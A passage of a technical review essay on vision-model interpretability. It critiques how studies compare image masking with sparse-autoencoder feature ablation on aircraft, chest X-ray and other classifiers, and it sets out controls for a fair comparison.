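Blurring the selected block lowered the class score 46 times as much as ablating the feature everywhere. It changed the label in 88 cases, compared with 18 for random blocks. Sharma concludes that the features identify regions that matter for the prediction, but that no single feature determines it.

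There are fewer than 400 separate photographs. The test set has about 1,000 images across 70 families, an average of 14 per family, yet all 50 patches for one feature show the Dash 8. Unless that aircraft is several times more common than average, some photographs must appear repeatedly. This makes the averages less certain, but it's unlikely to explain the difference between 88 and 18.

The control for blurring, which uses random patches, has two faults. Even in a tight crop, some random patches will show sky or runway, so the selected regions may have done better partly because they contained more of the aircraft. The control is also too strict when the random block overlaps the selected one, as half of the possible random blocks do if the selected patch is near the centre of the grid. A random patch on the aircraft, well away from the selected one, would be a better control.

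Blurring a 3 × 3 block instead of one patch raised the drop about 9-fold for selected regions and 13-fold for random ones, so a larger blur has a larger effect almost anywhere. The increase alone therefore doesn't support Sharma's interpretation that the evidence extends into the area around the selected patch, though that may be true.

### Why the larger drop doesn't settle the comparison

Blurring removed much more than ablation did. The activations have 49 positions and 8,192 features, so a table like the jay's would have about 400,000 cells, most of them near zero. Ablating a feature at one position removes one cell, and ablating it at every position removes 49. A full 3 × 3 block covers 73,728 cells, and blurring it also affects cells outside the block. Blurring should therefore cause a larger drop, even if the SAE had found exactly the right features.

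The edit's place in the network reduces the effect of a single-position ablation further, because the classifier then averages the 49 vectors. Let d be the feature's direction, f_i its strength at position i, and k the position of the single edit. If the class score were a weighted sum of the average with weights w, the two ablations would lower it by

one position: f_k (w·d)/49,
all positions: (Σ f_i)(w·d)/49.

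These formulas are approximate because ConvNeXt normalises the averaged vector before the last linear layer. Removing one feature slightly changes the vector's mean and spread, which rescales everything else.

Without the averaging, the drop of 0.007 would have been about 0.34, not far below the 0.478 from blurring one patch. Averaging doesn't dilute the effect of blurring in the same way, because blurring changes the pixels before the first layer and can affect the vectors at many positions. The ablation result is still a correct measure of how little one of 49 vectors contributes to the average.

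Ablating the feature everywhere avoids this problem and still produces a drop of only 0.098. That is about 14 times the single-position drop, so the feature's total strength must be about 14 times its peak. Since no position exceeds the peak, the features must be active on at least 14 of the 49 positions on average, more than a quarter of the image. That is a large area for features named after landing gear and windows, so either the names are too narrow or the network has already spread information about these parts across the image.

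Sharma also recorded the feature's strength at the selected position, which fell by an average of 0.310 when that patch was blurred and 1.578 when the whole block was. Strengths can't fall below zero, so the original must have averaged at least 1.578, and blurring the single patch removed at most a fifth of it. Han and colleagues found in CLIP that the patch where a feature is active may not contain everything that activates it. Even in the single-patch comparison, therefore, blurring and feature editing didn't remove the same thing.

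Removing the feature lowers the class score by 0.098, so losing it can directly explain only about 2% of the 4.503-point drop from blurring the block. Nearly all the rest must come from other features. Redundancy can't hide much of a feature's effect here, because features' contributions to the score are nearly additive this close to the output and no later layer can compensate for a missing feature. I therefore think these eight features individually contribute little to the class score.

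The aircraft parts these features are named after could still have a large effect on the score. Landing gear, for example, could affect it through dozens of features, each with a small effect. The SAE's training may have encouraged this, because its sparsity penalty averages over all 8,192 features and so penalizes each one only weakly. Sharma doesn't report how many features are active on a typical patch.

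The results for individual features show that the methods differ by more than scale.

| Main pattern | Blur 3 × 3 block: drop in score | Labels changed | Ablate everywhere: drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | 5.846 | 54% | 0.012 |
| Landing gear strut, Dash 8 | 5.644 | 24% | 0.151 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 4.765 | 38% | 0.081 |
| Wing and engine area, Boeing 747 | 4.629 | 22% | 0.237 |
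| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 4.303 | 4% | 0.073 |
| Windows of business jets | 4.221 | 16% | 0.038 |
| Windows of airliners | 3.925 | 12% | 0.074 |
| Struts of biplanes | 2.691 | 6% | 0.121 |

The two columns of score drops have a rank correlation of −0.07, and the flap fairings have the largest drop under blurring but the smallest under ablation. If blurring merely removed more of the same evidence, the two columns should rank the features similarly. Eight features are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the simplest explanation is that each block's importance depends mostly on what it contains besides the feature.

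The random features are a weak control, because Sharma doesn't mention choosing only active ones. Mannes and colleagues used a stricter control, with random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the position features. Zeroing these left the similarity between neighbouring patches close to its level in an unedited reconstruction, so the collapse seen after zeroing the position features wasn't a general effect of removing active features. Without such a control for the aircraft, we can't rule out that equally active random features would have lowered the score as much as the selected ones did.

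Flovik's near-total suppression of "church" shows that editing a single feature can have a large effect under other conditions. He made his edit after the averaging, so the averaging did not dilute it, and he could increase its strength until accuracy collapsed. Sharma removed only each feature's existing strength in each image, and chose features because they were recognisable rather than because they dominated a class. The contrast between the two studies is therefore weak evidence about aircraft and churches, or about whether SAEs work better on one classifier than on the other.

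### Other studies that intervene in both places

No other study appears to have masked pixels and ablated SAE features on the same images. The closest is Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, who remove the same cue from the image and from the network's activations, but without an SAE. They run the classifier on a photograph and on a copy without the cue. Then they return to the original photograph and, at one layer, replace the activation vectors at the cue's positions with those from the copy. The score is

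W = [f_c(x) − f_c(swap)] / [f_c(x) − f_c(copy)].

If removing the water from a photograph lowers the score from 9 to 5, a swap that lowers it to 5.4 gives W = 0.9, and one that lowers it only to 8.6 gives W = 0.1.

Wang and Lu tested this mainly on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where both the background and an accompanying object can be misleading cues. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue from the image clearly lowered the score. They report that in the middle layers, the difference between the two runs spreads beyond the cue's original positions, but swapping those positions still reproduces most of the effect. In later layers, the swap reproduces little of it, although removing the cue from the image still lowers the score.

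Some of this decline is inevitable, because Wang and Lu swap the patch vectors but not the class token. In a transformer that classifies from the class token, that token has already collected its information by the end of the last layer, so swapping patch vectors after that point can't change the result. Their experiment can still show how early the decline begins.

For the aircraft, their finding suggests that an edit at one position in a late layer would have had a small effect even with a perfect SAE. Replacing all 768 numbers at the landing gear's position would not remove any information that had already spread from there to the other 48 vectors. A weak effect from a late, local edit is therefore poor evidence that the classifier does not use the cue.

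*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) also edits both the network's representation and the image, starting with the representation. It first finds combinations of concepts whose removal from the representation changes the label, such as "sea" and "freight" for pictures of ships. An image-editing model then removes the same concepts from the pixels to test whether that changes the label too. This order is also useful for SAE features, because the internal edit identifies a property and people can then check whether it is gone from the edited picture.

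### Sparse features in a heatmap for chest X-rays

Sparse features can also help to make a heatmap, which researchers then test by masking. Šula's TU Wien thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), does this with TransMM, which makes heatmaps by multiplying a transformer's attention weights by their gradients and combining the results across layers. Šula uses an SAE to decide which patches should count for more or less in these attention maps. Šula doesn't ablate any features, so the thesis doesn't compare masking with feature editing.

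For each patch t, Šula multiplies every feature's strength f_k by the class score's sensitivity to that feature and adds up the products:

s_t = Σ_k f_k · (d_k · g_t),

where d_k is the feature's direction and g_t the gradient of the class score with respect to the patch's activation vector. Patches with an unusually high sum get more weight in the attention map, and patches with an unusually low one get less.

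Šula tested the heatmaps with three measures, all of which replace patches with the image's mean colour. Pixel flipping is a deletion test, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The faithfulness correlation here uses random sets of 20 patches. SaCo hides one group of patches at a time and checks whether groups with higher attribution have larger effects, giving a score from −1 to 1. The "shuffled" rows come from a control that randomly reassigns the SAE's directions to its features.

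| Images | Heatmap | SaCo | Correlation | Pixel-flipping area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With SAE | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | Shuffled SAE | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With SAE | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | Shuffled SAE | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | With SAE | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
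| | Shuffled SAE | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The SAE version did best in all nine comparisons. It improved pixel-flipping scores by 10.8% on chest X-rays, 3.5% on ImageNet and 1.8% on endoscopy images, though the last improvement wasn't statistically significant. Šula chose the layers and the strength of the correction on validation images using the same three measures, which gave the SAE version an advantage over plain TransMM. All three measures also depend on one replacement value.

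Šula concludes that the gains require features with the right meaning. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. Because g_t is the same for every feature, the sum equals

s_t = g_t · (Σ_k f_k d_k) = g_t · (x̂_t − b_dec),

the gradient multiplied by the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, minus its offset. How the SAE divides the vector into features makes no difference to the result. Since the reconstructions were mostly accurate, multiplying the gradient by the original activation vector, with the same offset subtracted, should work almost as well and needs no dictionary of features. Šula tested feature strengths alone and gradients alone, but not this version.

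The shuffled control doesn't show whether the features' meanings matter. Shuffling the directions gives features the wrong meanings, but it also stops the directions' weighted sum from reconstructing the activation vector, so the poor results may only show that the method needs the right vector. Even so, the shuffled version raised SaCo on the endoscopy images by about 40% as much as the real one.

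One of Šula's examples would suit a direct comparison. In CLIP, a feature that responded to watermarks and other text lowered the importance of patches with copyright labels. Šula suggests this probably prevents the model from using the text as a shortcut. But the correction changes only the heatmap, so the classifier still receives the same watermark. Covering the watermark in the image and ablating the feature in the network would show whether CLIP relies on the watermark.

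### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison uses the same images, class score and image regions for both methods. Sharma tested each feature where it was strongest, which shows what the feature can do at its best but not how often it matters, so the images shouldn't all be selected using the SAE. Half could come from the feature's strongest activations and half from a random sample of the class. Similarly, half of the masked regions could come from an occlusion map, so that masking doesn't depend on the SAE to find the important places.

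Wang and Lu's swap is a useful step between masking a region and ablating a feature. The table gives invented results for five runs on one image.

| Run | Drop in class score |
|---|---|
| Original image | 0 |
| Region masked in the image | 4.5 |
| All activation vectors in the region swapped for those from the masked image | 1.5 |
| Selected features ablated in the region | 0.4 |
| Selected features ablated everywhere | 0.9 |

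In this example, only a third of the masking effect remains in the region at the edited layer. The selected features have about a quarter of the effect of the full swap, and more than half of their total effect lies outside the region. Comparing only the 4.5 with the 0.9 would not separate these differences. The 1.5 may still include a reaction to the mask, since the swapped vectors come from a masked image.

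The disturbances also have to be comparable in size. Experimenters could measure how far each intervention moves the activation vectors at the edited layer, then ablate random active features until the vectors move equally far. If the selected features lower the class score much more than these random ones, their effect isn't just general damage. Li excludes features whose ablation changes the encoder's output by less than a ten-thousandth of its size. A similar limit would at least remove inactive features from a random control. For masking, the equivalent control is a region of the same size on the same object.

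A property may be spread over several features, so the experimenter should test groups as well as single features. Each group should be selected on one set of images and ablated on another, as Joseph and colleagues did with CLIP's misleading cues, because using the same images for both would favour features that happened to lower the score there. Adding features to the ablated group one at a time would show whether the effect grows steadily or, as with the position features, appears mainly when the last ones are removed. Repeating the test with a second SAE would show whether the result depends on one training run.

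Experimenters should also report each ablation with and without the SAE's reconstruction error added back. A large gap between the two results, like the one for position, suggests that the SAE has missed part of the property.

Both masking and feature editing need to be tested with several replacement values. For masking, Trędowicz and colleagues tested their heatmaps with ROAD's filling as well as a constant colour, and the concept study replaced the sea around ships with white, dirt or grass. If the drop is large with white but small with grass, the white area itself may cause much of the larger drop.

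Setting an activation inside the network to zero also replaces it with a particular value. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this on registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Setting them to zero in DINOv3 reduced classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, but replacing them with plausible values changed it by no more than one point. Zero is a more natural value for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most patches. But for a feature that is active on nearly every patch of a blue jay, its average strength in similar birds would be a better replacement.
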